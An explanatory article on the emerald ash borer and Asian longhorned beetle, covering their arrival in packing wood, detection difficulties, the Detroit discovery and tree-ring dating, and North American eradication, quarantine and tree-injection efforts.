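# The emerald ash borer and the Asian longhorned beetle: hidden spread, late discovery and eradication

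## Two wood-boring beetles and how they are found

The Asian longhorned beetle (*Anoplophora glabripennis*) and the emerald ash borer (*Agrilus planipennis*) are insects from East Asia whose larvae feed inside living trees and can kill them. Both reached North America in the late twentieth century. The longhorned beetle is large, black and white, and attacks maples and many other hardwoods. Its first self-sustaining population outside Asia turned up in New York in 1996. The ash borer is small and metallic green and lives almost entirely on ash. Entomologists identified it near Detroit in 2002. American agencies tried to eradicate both insects. They eliminated the longhorned beetle from Chicago and New Jersey, but they gave up on eradicating the ash borer after several years, and it kept spreading. The outcomes differed partly because of how each insect lives in a tree and how much of its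 presence is visible from the ground.

### Arrival in packing wood

Exporters box and brace heavy cargo with cheap timber in the form of pallets, crates, and dunnage (loose pieces that stop a load from shifting). A larva inside the timber travels with the cargo and can emerge as an adult at its destination.

Inspection records provide direct evidence that the longhorned beetle travels in wood packaging. Haack, Hérard and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Invasive Populations of Asian Longhorned Beetle and Citrus Longhorned Beetle*, counted 145 interceptions worldwide that they assigned to the species, the first in 1992. Of the infested packaging whose origin was known, 97% came from China. Chinese foresters had planted huge shelterbelts of poplar, much of it highly susceptible to the beetle, and after outbreaks began in the 1980s they cut more than 80 million infested trees in the region of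 Ningxia alone. Some of that timber very probably became packaging. Between 1985 and 1996, China's share of American imports rose from 1.1% to 6.4%, while its share of the insects that American inspectors caught in wood packaging rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. Inspectors check less than 2% of American imports, so these catches are a small sample of the insects that arrived.

The evidence that the ash borer reached North America in wood packaging is circumstantial. According to the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization's datasheet *Agrilus planipennis* (2021), no inspector has reported this species in wood packaging. American port inspectors did find beetles of the genus *Agrilus* 38 times between 1985 and 2000, 32 of them in dunnage or crating, but they identified them only to genus, and *Agrilus* has more than 3,200 species. Haack, Baranchikov and colleagues (2015), in *Emerald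 ash borer biology and invasion history*, call packaging the most likely source but add that nobody knows for certain. Herms and McCullough (2014), in *Emerald Ash Borer Invasion of North America*, give a reason to suspect packaging: in the 1980s and 1990s Chinese foresters planted North American white and green ash, which have little resistance to the borer, and its population there became very dense. Genetic evidence also suggests that the borer came from China.

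An international standard now requires exporters to heat packaging wood until its core has stayed at 56 °C for 30 minutes. The longhorned beetle was still moving through trade in 2008, after such measures had begun.

### Life under the bark

Both beetles do their damage as larvae, in the band of tissue between bark and wood. The inner bark, or phloem, carries sugars from the leaves, the outer sapwood carries water up from the roots, and the cambium between them makes new cells for both. A tree can grow around one tunnel. When tunnels run all the way around a branch or trunk, they girdle it, and the part beyond them dies.

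Adult longhorned beetles emerge mostly between May and July and feed on twigs and leaf stalks for 10 to 15 days. Each female then chews pits through the bark, usually on the upper trunk and main branches, and lays a single egg under each. The egg hatches within a week or two. The larva feeds first in the cambial layer and later bores an oval tunnel into the heartwood, where it pupates, and the adult chews its way out. The cycle generally takes one year, though two is common, and north of the Alps it takes two to three, according to EPPO's datasheet *Anoplophora glabripennis* (2020). Several generations can develop in one tree. After years of repeated attack, the tunnels cut off enough tissue and weaken the wood enough to kill the tree.

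The ash borer's larva stays shallower. Females lay 40 to 70 eggs on average, one at a time, in cracks in the bark. The hatchling bores through the outer bark and feeds from midsummer into autumn, leaving a winding gallery full of frass (droppings and wood dust). It spends the winter folded up in a small cell in the outer bark or sapwood and emerges the next spring or summer. In a healthy tree with few larvae, development often takes two years, which slows the growth of a new population and delays evidence of its presence.

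Estimates of how quickly the emerald ash borer kills an ash tree differ. Haack and colleagues, in the 2015 chapter, report that trees die over one to three years of successive attack, starting in the crown and moving down to the trunk. Herms and McCullough give two to four years from when crown decline becomes apparent, which should make the whole course longer. Tree size and attack density presumably explain some of the difference. Dieback in green and white ash became apparent once 25 to 35 adults had emerged per square metre of phloem, while larger ash trees killed by the borer produced about 105 per square metre on average. These figures suggest that a tree may already have released a quarter or more of its beetles by the time an observer sees anything wrong with it.

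In Asia, the borer mostly attacks ash trees weakened by drought or other stress. North American ashes did not evolve with the borer, and it kills healthy ones. The longhorned beetle kills healthy trees on both continents.

### What a person can see

Inspectors separate signs, which the insect leaves, from symptoms, which are the tree's response.

| | Asian longhorned beetle | Emerald ash borer |
|---|---|---|
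| Adult | 17–40 mm long, glossy black with white patches, banded antennae | 8.5–15 mm long, narrow, metallic blue-green |
| Where the eggs go | Chewed pits in the bark, one egg to a pit | Natural cracks in the bark, no pit |
| Exit hole | Round, usually 10–15 mm across | D-shaped, 3–4 mm across |
| Where attack begins | Upper trunk and main branches | Upper crown of large trees, often the trunk of small ones |
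| Crown | No symptoms for at least 3–4 years | May look healthy early on; thins and dies back as larvae multiply |
| Hosts | Trees of at least 15 families | Ash, and the white fringetree |
| Generation time | One year, often two, sometimes three | One year, or two in vigorous trees and cool climates |
| Long-range pheromone | None reported | None reported |

Crown symptoms give poor early warning of either insect, but the Asian longhorned beetle is conspicuous and leaves larger marks on the bark. Its exit hole is several times wider than the emerald ash borer's, which Herms and McCullough put at only 2–3 mm. It also leaves egg pits at the start of its life cycle, although EPPO cautions that these stay visible for only a few weeks. The exit holes of both species appear only when a beetle has already left the tree.

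Small holes high in a crown are easy to miss. Gubka, Dubec and colleagues (2026) report in *First Detection and Delimiting Survey of the Emerald Ash Borer* that Slovak surveyors searched an ash stand in 2025 and found no trace of the borer, where they now know it is present. Native bark beetles in those trees make round holes of about the same size. Ash dieback, a fungal disease, thins crowns similarly, so inspectors could learn very little from a sick-looking ash. They had to peel bark and look for galleries.

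The longhorned beetle attacks many more kinds of tree than the borer. Its main host in both North America and Europe is maple, followed by trees such as birch, willow, elm and horse chestnut. It can also complete its development in ash, though not in every tree it attacks. As late as 2014, Herms and McCullough wrote that ash was the borer's only known host in North America. Researchers have since found the borer in the white fringetree, a relative of ash that dies of the attack much less often. Surveyors can therefore limit their search for the borer to ash and fringetree, but they have to check most of the trees on a street for the longhorned beetle.

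### Searching without a lure

Some forest insects are easy to find because chemists can copy the scent that draws the males. The gypsy moth is the standard example. Each year, American agencies hang about 100,000 traps baited with a synthetic version of the female's pheromone in places where the moth has not settled. A catch shows them where to look next. Liebhold and Kean (2018), in *Eradication and containment of non-native forest insects*, list 109 successful eradications of this moth in North America and 10 failures, and credit much of that record to the traps.

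Nobody has reported a comparable scent in either beetle. Adults find each other by sight, by touch and by pheromones that work only at close range. Traps for the borer are sticky purple or green prisms baited with leaf scents. In Lombardy, inspectors have used baited traps against the longhorned beetle for years, with the best results in young outbreaks and in those close to eradication. In their review, Herms and McCullough judged a girdled ash to be the most effective tool for finding the borer. Crews strip a ring of bark from a tree in spring, which stresses it and attracts egg-laying females. In autumn or winter they peel the whole trunk and look for larvae. Each use destroys a tree and takes a good deal of labour.

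Crews still search for the longhorned beetle mainly by eye, with the help of binoculars, bucket trucks, tree climbers and, in several European countries, sniffer dogs. Some return in winter, when exit holes are easier to see on bare branches.

### The order of a response

A response begins when someone, often a member of the public, hands in an odd beetle and a specialist confirms the species. By then most of the detection delay, the time between establishment and recognised discovery, has passed. A single beetle need not mean an established population. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1952* (2025), which sets the current European rules for the longhorned beetle, lets authorities skip the full response if the insect came in with wood and has not bred, provided they eliminate it and, in most cases, keep surveying the surroundings for at least four years.

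Delimitation comes next. Crews survey outward from the find to learn how far the pest has spread, and they push the boundary out each time they find another infested tree. The European rules require a survey that would detect, with 95% confidence, an infestation of 1% of the plants. If a share *p* of the trees is infested, and an inspector who looks at an infested tree recognises it with probability *s*, then the chance of at least one detection among *n* randomly chosen trees is

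1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1% and perfect inspectors, 299 trees are enough. The number rises to 598 if inspectors recognise half of the infested trees they look at, and to 2,995 if they recognise one in ten, so a pest that is harder to see costs more to map. Real infestations also cluster, which makes a random sample less informative than the formula implies.

Routine surveys in places with no known infestation have to accept a lower limit on the size of infestation they can find. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *2026 ALHB External Survey Protocol* (2026) aims to make sure that target cities have no longhorned beetle infestation with a radius of 750 metres or more, so a smaller one could go undetected.

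Delimitation also has to account for satellite populations, which are separate colonies ahead of the main infestation. Beetles fly short distances, but people drive firewood and nursery trees across states, so a survey that stops where the continuous infestation seems to end can miss the most important colonies. Gubka and colleagues report that inspectors checked 2,250 points in one month and found infested trees as far as 24 km outside the main area. Crews therefore also trace shipments of wood and plants that left the area before anyone knew of the pest.

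A quarantine then legally bans moving wood, plants or other carriers out of the mapped area. Meanwhile, crews fell each infested tree (one that shows the pest or its signs) and chip or burn it. In Canada, the chips had to measure less than 15 mm on a side, too small for the immature stages to survive in. It is harder to decide what to do with high-risk host trees, which are nearby trees of a susceptible kind on which nobody has found any sign of the pest. The European rules call for felling these too, if they belong to one of seven genera, within a radius of at least 100 metres around each infested tree. American programmes have felled some and treated many others with a systemic insecticide, a chemical that the tree carries through its tissues. The usual one, imidacloprid, reaches both larvae under the bark and adults feeding on the twigs, including those in trees that inspectors wrongly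 passed as clean.

After that, the programme consists mostly of repeat surveys. The 2010 review by Haack and colleagues found that surveys took 65% of federal spending on the American programme against the longhorned beetle through 2001, and control took 19%. Eradication means removing every member of the population from a defined area. American policy allowed officials to declare it after four successive surveys found nothing, while European rules require at least four consecutive years without a find. A larva can spend two or three years inside a tree, so one year without a find is weak evidence of eradication.

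Some outbreaks are never declared eradicated. If four years of surveys show that eradication is impossible, European authorities may switch to containment, which means slowing or stopping the spread without trying to remove the pest. The British government aims for both containment and eradication from the start, according to its plan for longhorned beetle outbreaks, Defra's *Anoplophora glabripennis* (2022).

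### Why very small populations may die out

Most insects that arrive in a new country fail to establish themselves there. A handful of beetles can vanish through bad luck, such as a cold spring or a run of male offspring. They can also be subject to the Allee effect, a fall in population growth as a population becomes sparser. Liebhold and Kean list several causes: adults fail to find mates, predators eat a larger share of a small group, and some species need numbers to overcome a tree's defences. Where the effect is strong there is a threshold below which the population tends to shrink to nothing. A common textbook model is

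d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(*N*/*A* − 1)(1 − *N*/*K*),

in which *N* is the number of insects, *r* sets the pace of change, *K* is the most that the habitat can support, and *A* is the threshold. When *N* is below *A* the first bracket is negative and numbers fall. Suppose *A* were 20: a group of 15 beetles would dwindle, and a group of 25 would grow.

This makes eradication easier, because a programme can succeed without killing every insect if it pushes the population below *A* and keeps it isolated. It also makes an early find more valuable than the number of trees saved would suggest, since a young population is closer to the threshold.

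How much the effect helps against these two beetles is less clear. Without a long-range pheromone, a few adults scattered over a neighbourhood might well fail to meet. But most longhorned beetles stay close to the tree they came out of, which keeps potential mates together, and ash borers of both sexes gather on ash trees, where the males search by sight. Each of these habits would lower the threshold. American crews have treated the same apparently clean trees for at least three years in a row, rather than relying on the last few beetles to die out on their own.

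## The emerald ash borer around Detroit, found in 2002

When entomologists identified the emerald ash borer in July 2002, its North American population was already far too large to die out on its own. Millions of ash trees around Detroit were dead or dying. An arborist had noticed the problem about four years earlier, and specialists had spent the previous thirteen months trying to explain it.

### From "ash decline" to an unknown beetle

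The fullest history of the discovery is Jordan Marché's *Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me* (Forest History Today, 2012), for which he interviewed the scientists involved. In June 2001 arborists in the suburbs west of Detroit began calling David Roberts, a plant pathologist with Michigan State University's extension service, about ash trees with dying crowns. One of the first cases he examined was a group of about 80 ashes at a condominium complex. Guerin Wilkinson, the arborist who had urged him to look, had noticed the problem three years earlier but had not reported it.

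All 80 trees looked sick in the same way, so Roberts first suspected a herbicide. He dropped that idea after finding hundreds more sick trees across several square miles, on properties whose owners looked after their trees differently. He next suspected ash yellows, a disease that thins the crown and can make a tree put out clusters of shoots. Its cause is a phytoplasma, a relative of bacteria, which leafhoppers carry between trees. But the shoots on the Detroit ashes did not look right to him, so he settled on the noncommittal name "ash decline". A genetic test for the phytoplasma would have helped, but it worked best on leaves unfolding in spring, eight or nine months away, and would cost thousands of dollars that he did not have.

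The search for ash yellows led to the beetle by accident. Live tissue from the lower trunk can also contain the phytoplasma, so Roberts asked arborists to send him some. In September 2001 Mike Meyers, an arborist in Canton, got a client's permission to cut into a sick ash for a sample. He found whitish larvae and winding tunnels under the bark.

Howard Russell, the university's insect diagnostician, identified the larva as a metallic wood-boring beetle, probably in the genus *Agrilus*, but could not determine its species because the available keys did not distinguish species by their larvae. He suspected the two-lined chestnut borer, a native beetle common in Michigan. Roberts doubted this because nobody had recorded that beetle in ash. As of 1994, entomologists knew of 57 *Agrilus* species in the northeastern United States, and none of them used ash. In hindsight, this strongly suggested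 that the insect was foreign. But Russell had no specimen of the Asian species to compare with his larva, and a colleague later doubted that he could have suspected an invader.

State nursery inspectors had made the same mistake several years earlier. They had seen D-shaped exit holes in young ash trees for sale, attributed them to the chestnut borer and not investigated further. Roberts learned of this only after his own discovery. This was probably the best missed chance to find the beetle earlier, because nursery trees are small enough to inspect closely and people were later found to have spread the beetle partly by shipping them.

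Identifying the species required an adult beetle, so Roberts and Carl Dollhopf, a retired head of the state's nursery inspections, each kept infested wood over the winter, Dollhopf in a metal can in his garage. Meanwhile, many scientists and officials still favoured ash yellows as the explanation. Roberts raised more than $6,000 to test for it and sent about 65 leaf samples to a laboratory in the spring. Five tested positive, but he had deliberately taken two of those near Ann Arbor, outside the area of decline. The other three were far too few to account for the dying trees.

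The first adult emerged in Roberts's laboratory in late May 2002. He waited until 14 June to take specimens to the university's entomologists, to be sure that all his logs were producing the same insect. The entomologists could not match it to any North American species. Haack, Jendek and colleagues (2002), in *The Emerald Ash Borer*, report that five American beetle experts then agreed that the insect was exotic and probably Asian, but could not name it. On 30 June one of the five, Richard Westcott of the Oregon Department of Agriculture, emailed photographs to Eduard Jendek in Slovakia, an authority on Asian *Agrilus*. Jendek suggested *Agrilus planipennis* the next day and confirmed it from specimens on 9 July.

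The beetle was identified ten months after Meyers's client let him open the tree. Most of that time was spent waiting for larvae to mature, and once Roberts had an adult, identifying it took about six weeks. State and federal officials visited the trees on 25 June, doubting that a foreign borer could be responsible, but fresh galleries in otherwise healthy ashes convinced them. On 16 July the Michigan Department of Agriculture announced the find and quarantined ash trees and ash wood in five counties.

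Nobody looked under the bark before 2001, partly because sick ash trees were common. Poland and McCullough (2006) note in *Emerald Ash Borer* that ash had been declining across the upper Midwest and the Northeast for about 20 years, and that native borers often colonise trees that are already dying. Southeastern Michigan also had droughts in 1998, 1999 and 2001, so each dying tree had a plausible ordinary cause. In *Forest History Today*, Marché argues that residents of the blue-collar suburbs where the outbreak began paid less attention to trees than homeowners in a richer district would have, but he offers no comparison that would test this. His account suggests that the larger problem was communication, because Wilkinson and the nursery inspectors noticed something odd but neither told anyone who could investigate.

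### Dating the invasion from tree rings

In July 2002 officials thought the beetle had been in Michigan for at least five years. Scarr, McCullough and Howse (2002), in *Forest Health Alert*, based that figure on trees it had already killed. Siegert, McCullough and colleagues (2014) made a better estimate in *Dendrochronological reconstruction of the epicentre and early spread of emerald ash borer*. They used dendrochronology, the dating of wood by its annual rings, to work out when and where the ash trees had died.

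They began by laying a grid over 1.5 million hectares of southeastern Michigan, including the six counties of the first quarantine. Between 2004 and 2006 they drilled thin cores from the trunks of ash trees at points 4.8 km apart, or 2.4 km apart in the most heavily infested part. At each point they sampled trees that the borer had killed if they could find any, and declining or healthy ones otherwise. *Emerald ash borers were in US long before first detection* (2014), Michigan State's announcement of the results, gives the total as more than 1,000 trees.

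The team then had to find the year each tree had died. Counting rings was not enough, because a dead trunk might have stood for one year or for seven, so they used cross-dating. Trees in one region grow narrow rings in the same bad years and wide rings in the same good ones, so a sequence of ring widths can be matched to specific calendar years. The team measured ring widths to a hundredth of a millimetre and compared each core with a master chronology from ash trees around the study area. For example, if the master showed unusually narrow rings in 1988 and 1991, a dead tree whose tenth and seventh rings in from the bark were narrow grew its last ring in 1997.

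For each grid point, the researchers kept the earliest death they could attribute to the borer. They then interpolated between the points to map the years in which ash trees began to die, and measured how quickly the edge of the dying area had moved.

The earliest ash deaths were in 1997. *Reconstruction of a biological invasion* (Siegert, McCullough and colleagues, 2009), a preliminary analysis from the same project, placed the epicentre around Westland and Garden City, two adjoining suburbs west of Detroit. Roberts and Dollhopf had seen severe ash decline in both suburbs in August 2001.

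The beetle arrives in a place years before trees there start to die. The researchers had found that this delay was three to five years at several smaller, outlying infestations. Subtracting that from 1997 gives 1992 to 1994, and the 2014 paper concludes that the beetle was probably established by the early to mid-1990s at the latest. The university's announcement is a little more definite, giving 1992 or 1993 and "perhaps even earlier".

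The earlier end of the range seems more likely. A dead street tree seldom stands for seven years, so homeowners and city crews had probably removed some of the first trees killed before the team arrived. The three-to-five-year lag comes from colonies that people started by moving infested wood or nursery trees, and a load of firewood can release many beetles at once. Deborah McCullough, the entomologist on the team, suspects that the original introduction was only a few live insects, which would have needed longer to build up.

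The edge of the area of dying ash trees advanced by 3.84 km a year from 1998 to 2001 and by 12.97 km a year from 2001 to 2003. Siegert and colleagues attribute the acceleration to satellite colonies, which grew until they merged with the main infestation. About 7.4 new satellites appeared each year, on average 24.5 km from their source. If the main infestation and a satellite 24.5 km away both expand by 3.84 km a year, they meet in a little over three years, and the edge then jumps to the far side of the satellite. Satellites that appeared in 1998 would therefore have merged around 2001, when the acceleration began. The timing matches this closely partly by luck, since the jumps varied in length, but merging satellites can speed up the edge without the beetles flying any faster.

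The speeds are less certain than the pattern of slow spread followed by fast spread. The preliminary analysis put them at 6.5 and 30 km a year, roughly twice the final figures, but both versions show the same pattern. The speeds were also estimated from tree deaths, which lag infestation. A constant lag would not affect the speeds, but trees die sooner where beetles are dense, as Haack and colleagues noted in 2002, so some of the apparent acceleration may have been quicker deaths rather than faster spread. By 2003 the infestation had also spread beyond the six counties that the grid covered.

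The dates and the account of the discovery show three stages in the detection delay. For the first four or five years after the beetle arrived, it killed no trees, and people could have found it only by peeling bark or spotting a small hole high in a crown. Trees then died for about four more years before anyone investigated, and diagnosis took the final year. By then the beetle was spreading more than three times as fast as in the late 1990s, so a month's delay in 2002 let it spread farther than a month's delay in 1998.

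### What officials faced in 2002 and 2003

The first surveys, in the summer of 2002, covered at least 25 sites in each of 13 counties and found the borer in five. A sixth county joined the quarantine in September. Entomologists and regulators concluded that trees were probably dying across more than 1,000 square miles (2,600 km²). Poland and McCullough report a first estimate that the beetle had killed or was killing 5 to 7 million ash trees in the six counties. Surveyors judged this from crowns, shoots, bark cracks and exit holes, so the figure may include trees that were sick for other reasons, and it leaves out infested trees that still looked healthy. The forests of the six counties held about 31 million ash trees, not counting those in streets and gardens.

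On 10 July 2002, Ontario's forest health specialists found the beetle in Windsor, Canada, across the river from Detroit. The Windsor trees showed only one or two years of attack, which suggested that the beetle had crossed from Michigan.

More systematic surveys in 2003 found a larger infestation. Ken Rauscher and Victor Mastro, who worked for the state and federal agencies running the response, reported in a paper collected in the USDA Forest Service's *Emerald Ash Borer* (2004) that it covered 2,500 square miles (6,500 km²) in 13 counties. The area held about 650,000 landscape ash trees, half of them already declining or dead, and more than 10.5 million forest ash trees that the beetle had infested or might infest. The increase in area reflected both better searching and new spread, but nobody could tell how much each contributed.

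### Why the core was given up

Officials received two sets of advice in 2002 that differed somewhat. *Invasive Forest Pests* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, describes both. The New Pest Advisory Group of the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the federal agency that leads the response to new plant pests, held two telephone conferences in July and August. The group concluded that the beetle was too widespread to eradicate, and that an attempt would make sense only if Canada made one too. It recommended slowing the spread while scientists looked for better methods.

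In October a panel of scientists was more ambitious, calling for urgent action to contain the beetle, reduce its numbers and ultimately eradicate it with Canada's cooperation. It warned that ash could otherwise be lost as a forest and landscape tree. A Canadian panel reached a similar view. The resulting plan divided the land into zones. In a suppression zone outside the generally infested area, crews would sharply reduce the beetle's numbers. Beyond that, they would closely monitor a firebreak with few ash trees. The distant last stage was to eradicate the beetle from the core, for which there was no method yet.

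Rauscher and Mastro expected all 650,000 landscape ashes in the infested area to die eventually. By 2006 the federal strategy called for little surveying or eradication in southeastern Michigan. GAO found that neither APHIS nor the state had carried out large-scale tree removals there; cities took down their own dead trees.

One reason was the number of trees. Felling was the only proven way to eliminate the beetle from an area, and insecticide treatment was impractical over an infestation of that size. Up to the time of Poland and McCullough's article, crews in Michigan, Ohio and Indiana had removed about 290,000 ash trees for eradication and containment, around a twentieth of the number already dead or dying in the six counties in 2002. Another reason was cost. At small outlying colonies, crews cut every ash within half a mile of an infested tree, at an average of about $500,000 a site.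 If each site were a single circle of that radius, covering 2,500 square miles at the same price would have cost about $1.6 billion. This estimate is crude and probably too high, since many sites must have been larger than one circle. By 2006 the Department of Agriculture had budgeted a little over $420 million for the ash borer, the longhorned beetle and a third forest pest combined.

Still, APHIS valued the country's urban ash trees alone at $20 to $60 billion, so cost alone does not settle whether giving up was right. The harder obstacle was that nobody knew where the infestation ended. Liebhold and Kean say eradication should be considered only when a survey tool can find populations while they are small, and none existed for this beetle. By 2003 it was clear that visual surveys missed most lightly infested trees. In 2004, a grid of girdled ashes in Michigan showed that the main infestation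 reached much further than mapped, and revealed new colonies in trees with few or no outward symptoms. A felling campaign in 2002 would have left beetles outside the felled area, as well as in Ontario.

The first advisory group's judgement about the core therefore looks sound, given the tools of the time. The agencies worked instead at its edges, felling trees at outlying colonies and, in Ontario, clearing the ash from a belt of land.

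## Attempts to stop the emerald ash borer after its discovery

Ontario's ash-free belt and the felling of trees at outlying colonies contained the emerald ash borer for a few years at most, so the agencies relied instead on restricting the movement of wood and keeping individual trees alive.

### The ash-free belt in Ontario

Windsor is near the end of a peninsula between Lake Erie and Lake St. Clair, so a barrier against beetles flying east only had to run from one lake to the other. Crews cut every ash in a belt at the west end of Chatham-Kent, the municipality next to Windsor's Essex County. A Canadian Food Inspection Agency notice gives the belt's width as 8 to 10 km. The agency (2004) announced that the work had ended in March 2004 and that new regulations restricted planting ash in the belt or carrying ash wood and firewood through it. *RMD-13-01* (2014), the agency's record of why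 it later changed its approach, puts the number of trees cut at about 150,000. Essex County had an estimated 1 million ash trees at risk, according to *Managing the emerald ash borer in Canada* (Marchant, 2007).

The beetle soon turned up east of the belt. The agency's 2014 document dates the find to January 2005, but the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's older *Forestry Surveys* dates it to early 2004. Adults fly only in the warm months, so any beetle found in early 2004 came from an egg laid in 2003 or earlier, before crews had finished the belt. If the find was in January 2005, the beetles had one summer to cross after the cutting ended. But surveyors found infested ash at 94 of the 3,460 sites they searched in Chatham-Kent in 2004 and 2005. The agency estimates that adults fly 1.5 to 3 km a year on average and that fewer than 1% go much farther. Colonising that many sites across a 10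 km gap in one summer would have taken a great many of those rare longer flights. Liebhold and Kean conclude that the beetles had probably settled there before the cutting, and they are very likely right on either date.

Some beetles had gone much farther. Staff of Ontario's natural resources ministry found the borer in Toronto in late 2007, and Landscape Ontario, a trade association, relayed a first estimate that it had been there for about five years. That would put its arrival around 2002, before the belt existed. Surveyors found the beetle in the city of London, between Chatham and Toronto, in autumn 2006, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2007) attributed the infestation to people moving infested material rather than to natural spread. A belt without ash could not stop people from carrying the beetle across it in firewood. It might not have stopped flying beetles for long either,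 since some adults have flown more than 20 km when tethered to laboratory flight mills.

### Felling around Chatham

The agency then felled trees around the infestations found east of the belt. In Chatham-Kent it removed 49,841 ashes, taking each infested tree and every other ash within 500 metres of one. This was an average of about 530 trees for each of the 94 infested sites. *Forestry Surveys* says that the felling began early in 2005, whereas Liebhold and Kean place it late that year. The agency's own date fits better with the surveys that led to the felling.

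Surveyors later found infested trees outside this zone too. Its 500-metre radius was probably too small even for ordinary flights. *Multi-model assessments to characterize occurrences of emerald ash borer* (Sambaraju, Powell and Beaudoin, 2025) cites field studies in which beetles started new attacks up to about 650 metres from the trees they had emerged from. The zone would miss some of those attacks, including any from the summers before anyone noticed the colony. When the agency later aged trees at newly found sites, it found that the beetle had usually been there for three to four years. The same was probably true at Chatham, so the beetles outside the zone were most likely there before the felling.

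By the time of the Toronto find, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2007) no longer considered tree removal an effective control and had concluded that it would cost more than the damage it prevented.

### Colonies that people started

The best-timed American attempt followed a breach of the quarantine in 2003, when a Michigan nursery shipped infested young ash trees to a nursery in Prince George's County, Maryland. Officials discovered the shipment that August, months after it arrived, by which time some of the trees had gone on to Fairfax County, Virginia. Crews destroyed the trees they could trace and felled the ash nearby, but surveyors found infested ash in Prince George's County again in 2006, and the beetle turned up in Fairfax County in 2008.

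Eradication failed in Maryland even though the beetle was found within months of its arrival and officials had a shipment to trace. Those months included most of a summer, long enough for adults to emerge and lay eggs in trees outside the nursery. Those trees would have shown no signs of infestation when crews inspected them. The origin of the beetles found in Virginia is less clear, since they could have descended from the 2003 shipment or arrived separately in firewood.

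Ohio started felling trees around its own colonies in 2003, but new colonies kept appearing there too. Liebhold and Kean report that attempts on satellite populations failed elsewhere in both countries, and the database they use lists one successful eradication of this beetle and 26 failures.

Ward, Fei and Liebhold (2020), in *Temporal dynamics and drivers of landscape-level spread by emerald ash borer*, measured how often new colonies appeared. Using the federal list of infested counties, they recorded a jump when a newly infested county had no neighbours that were infested the year before. They found 231 jumps between 2003 and 2018, about 14 a year. The average jump was 93 km, and 29% were longer than 100 km. The longest took the beetle to Boulder County, Colorado, in 2013, about 800 km from the nearest county known to be infested.

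The team also tested whether planners could have estimated the length of these jumps early on. As around Detroit, spread speeds up once satellites merge with the main infestation, which takes *L*/2*c* years if a satellite starts at a distance *L* and both expand at a speed *c*. If that happens *t* years after spread begins, then

*L* = 2*ct*.

Spread began around 1997 and sped up around 2002, so *t* is 5. The tree-ring work around Detroit gives a speed of about 4.7 km a year, measured as growth in the radius of the infested area, which implies a jump of 47 km. The county records give 13.8 km a year and a jump of 138 km. The true average lay between the two. These figures are rough, but even from the lower one, surveyors in 2003 would have had reason to search well beyond the neighbouring townships.

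Lack of money was at most part of the reason that felling trees failed to eliminate outlying colonies. At an average of $500,000 a site, clearing one colony in each of 14 newly infested counties would have cost about $7 million a year. But officials often learned of a colony only after it had produced others. The beetle also spread each year to an average of 50 more counties that bordered infested ones.

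### The quarantine and its repeal

From 2002 the United States and Canada restricted the movement of ash wood, ash nursery trees and firewood out of infested areas. Nobody has cleanly measured how much this slowed the beetle. Ward and colleagues tracked the radius of a circle with the same area as all the infested counties combined. The radius grew 31 km a year from 2002 to 2012, 56 km a year from 2012 to 2015, and 35 km a year after that. Growth dipped soon after 2002, which might be an early effect of the quarantines and the publicity around them. But inspectors searched unusually hard after the discovery and probably found several old colonies at once, so the earliest growth figures may be too high. The slowdown after 2015 probably has less to do with the quarantines, because by then the beetle had reached most of the high-risk counties in the East.

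The US Department of Agriculture repealed its domestic quarantine in a rule published in December 2020 that took effect in January 2021. It shifted its effort to biological control and to breeding ash trees that resist the beetle. Canada kept its rules and now treats every state in the continental United States as possibly infested, according to a Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2025) consultation paper on what to do next.

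The Canadian case for regulation depends on the value of delay. If a city's ash trees die over fifteen years rather than five, the city can spread out the cost of removing them, and the trees give shade in the meantime. Researchers also gain time to find a better response. An economic analysis by the Canadian Forest Service in 2020 found that the rules would pay for themselves if they slowed the beetle's spread to new places by as little as 10%, but it did not establish whether they slow it that much. The agency says the rules work well for the forest industry, whose shipments it can monitor. It is much less able to check people who take firewood to a campsite or cottage, and it suspects that they are now the main carriers.

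The two countries may disagree partly because of what each still has to protect. Western Canadian cities have many planted ash trees that the beetle has not reached. In parts of western Ontario and southern Manitoba, ash makes up as much as a quarter of the forest canopy. The consultation set out four options, ranging from the present practice of adding counties one by one to full deregulation. The agency preferred to regulate Ontario, Quebec, New Brunswick and Nova Scotia as whole provinces. The agency would no longer have to survey them every year, and the West would be better protected. But people could also move ash wood freely within the regulated area, which would speed the beetle's arrival in the remaining healthy stands there. Many of those stands are black ash, for which Indigenous basket makers have no native substitute. The consultation closed on 30 November 2025.

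### Keeping some trees alive

Once the beetle is established, an owner can still save a tree by injecting it with a systemic insecticide. Mississauga, a city next to Toronto, has done this on a large scale. The beetle turned up there in 2008, when nearly a tenth of the city's 2.1 million trees were ash. In 2012 the council approved a levy of about C$51 million over ten years to treat healthy city-owned ashes and replace the rest.

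Martin, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *A bioeconomic analysis of objective-based management options for late-stage emerald ash borer*, used the city's records to model what it should do with its remaining trees. In their model, 2.8% of injected ashes die each year, compared with 20% of untreated ones, a figure they took from earlier work. At those rates, 753 of every 1,000 injected trees would be alive after ten years, compared with 107 of every 1,000 untreated ones.

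The city has lost its ashes much faster than 2.8% a year. It originally marked about 20,000 for injection, and only 1,490 city-owned ashes remain. Losing 2.8% a year for twelve years would have left more than 14,000. Some of the marked trees may never have received the full course, and the city may have removed others that were already failing. A death rate measured in the surviving trees could also understate losses in the early years, when the beetle was most abundant. So 2.8% is better read as the death rate among trees the city kept treating than as a forecast for a city starting treatment. The surviving trees also grow more slowly than they used to, and their condition is declining.

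Injecting an ash costs C$3.325 per centimetre of trunk diameter every two years, or about C$166 for a 50 cm trunk. Removing a tree of that size costs C$855, and establishing a young replacement costs about C$850. Ignoring inflation and tree growth, ten injections over twenty years cost roughly as much as removing and replacing the tree once, and the city still has to remove the ash eventually. In the model, stopping injections and removing trees as they die is cheapest over twenty years. Injection preserves the most ash and avoids sudden bills. A city that wants to keep its total number of trees, or get the most value after costs, does better by planting other species now and gradually ending injections.

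Forests have too many trees for owners to inject them all with insecticide. Researchers have tried an approach called SLAM, for "slow ash mortality", in which crews inject some trees and girdle others as traps, which they destroy before the larvae mature. Liebhold and Kean credit this kind of work with some success in slowing ash deaths where the beetle was already established. Crews have to keep repeating the work because it does not eradicate the beetle.

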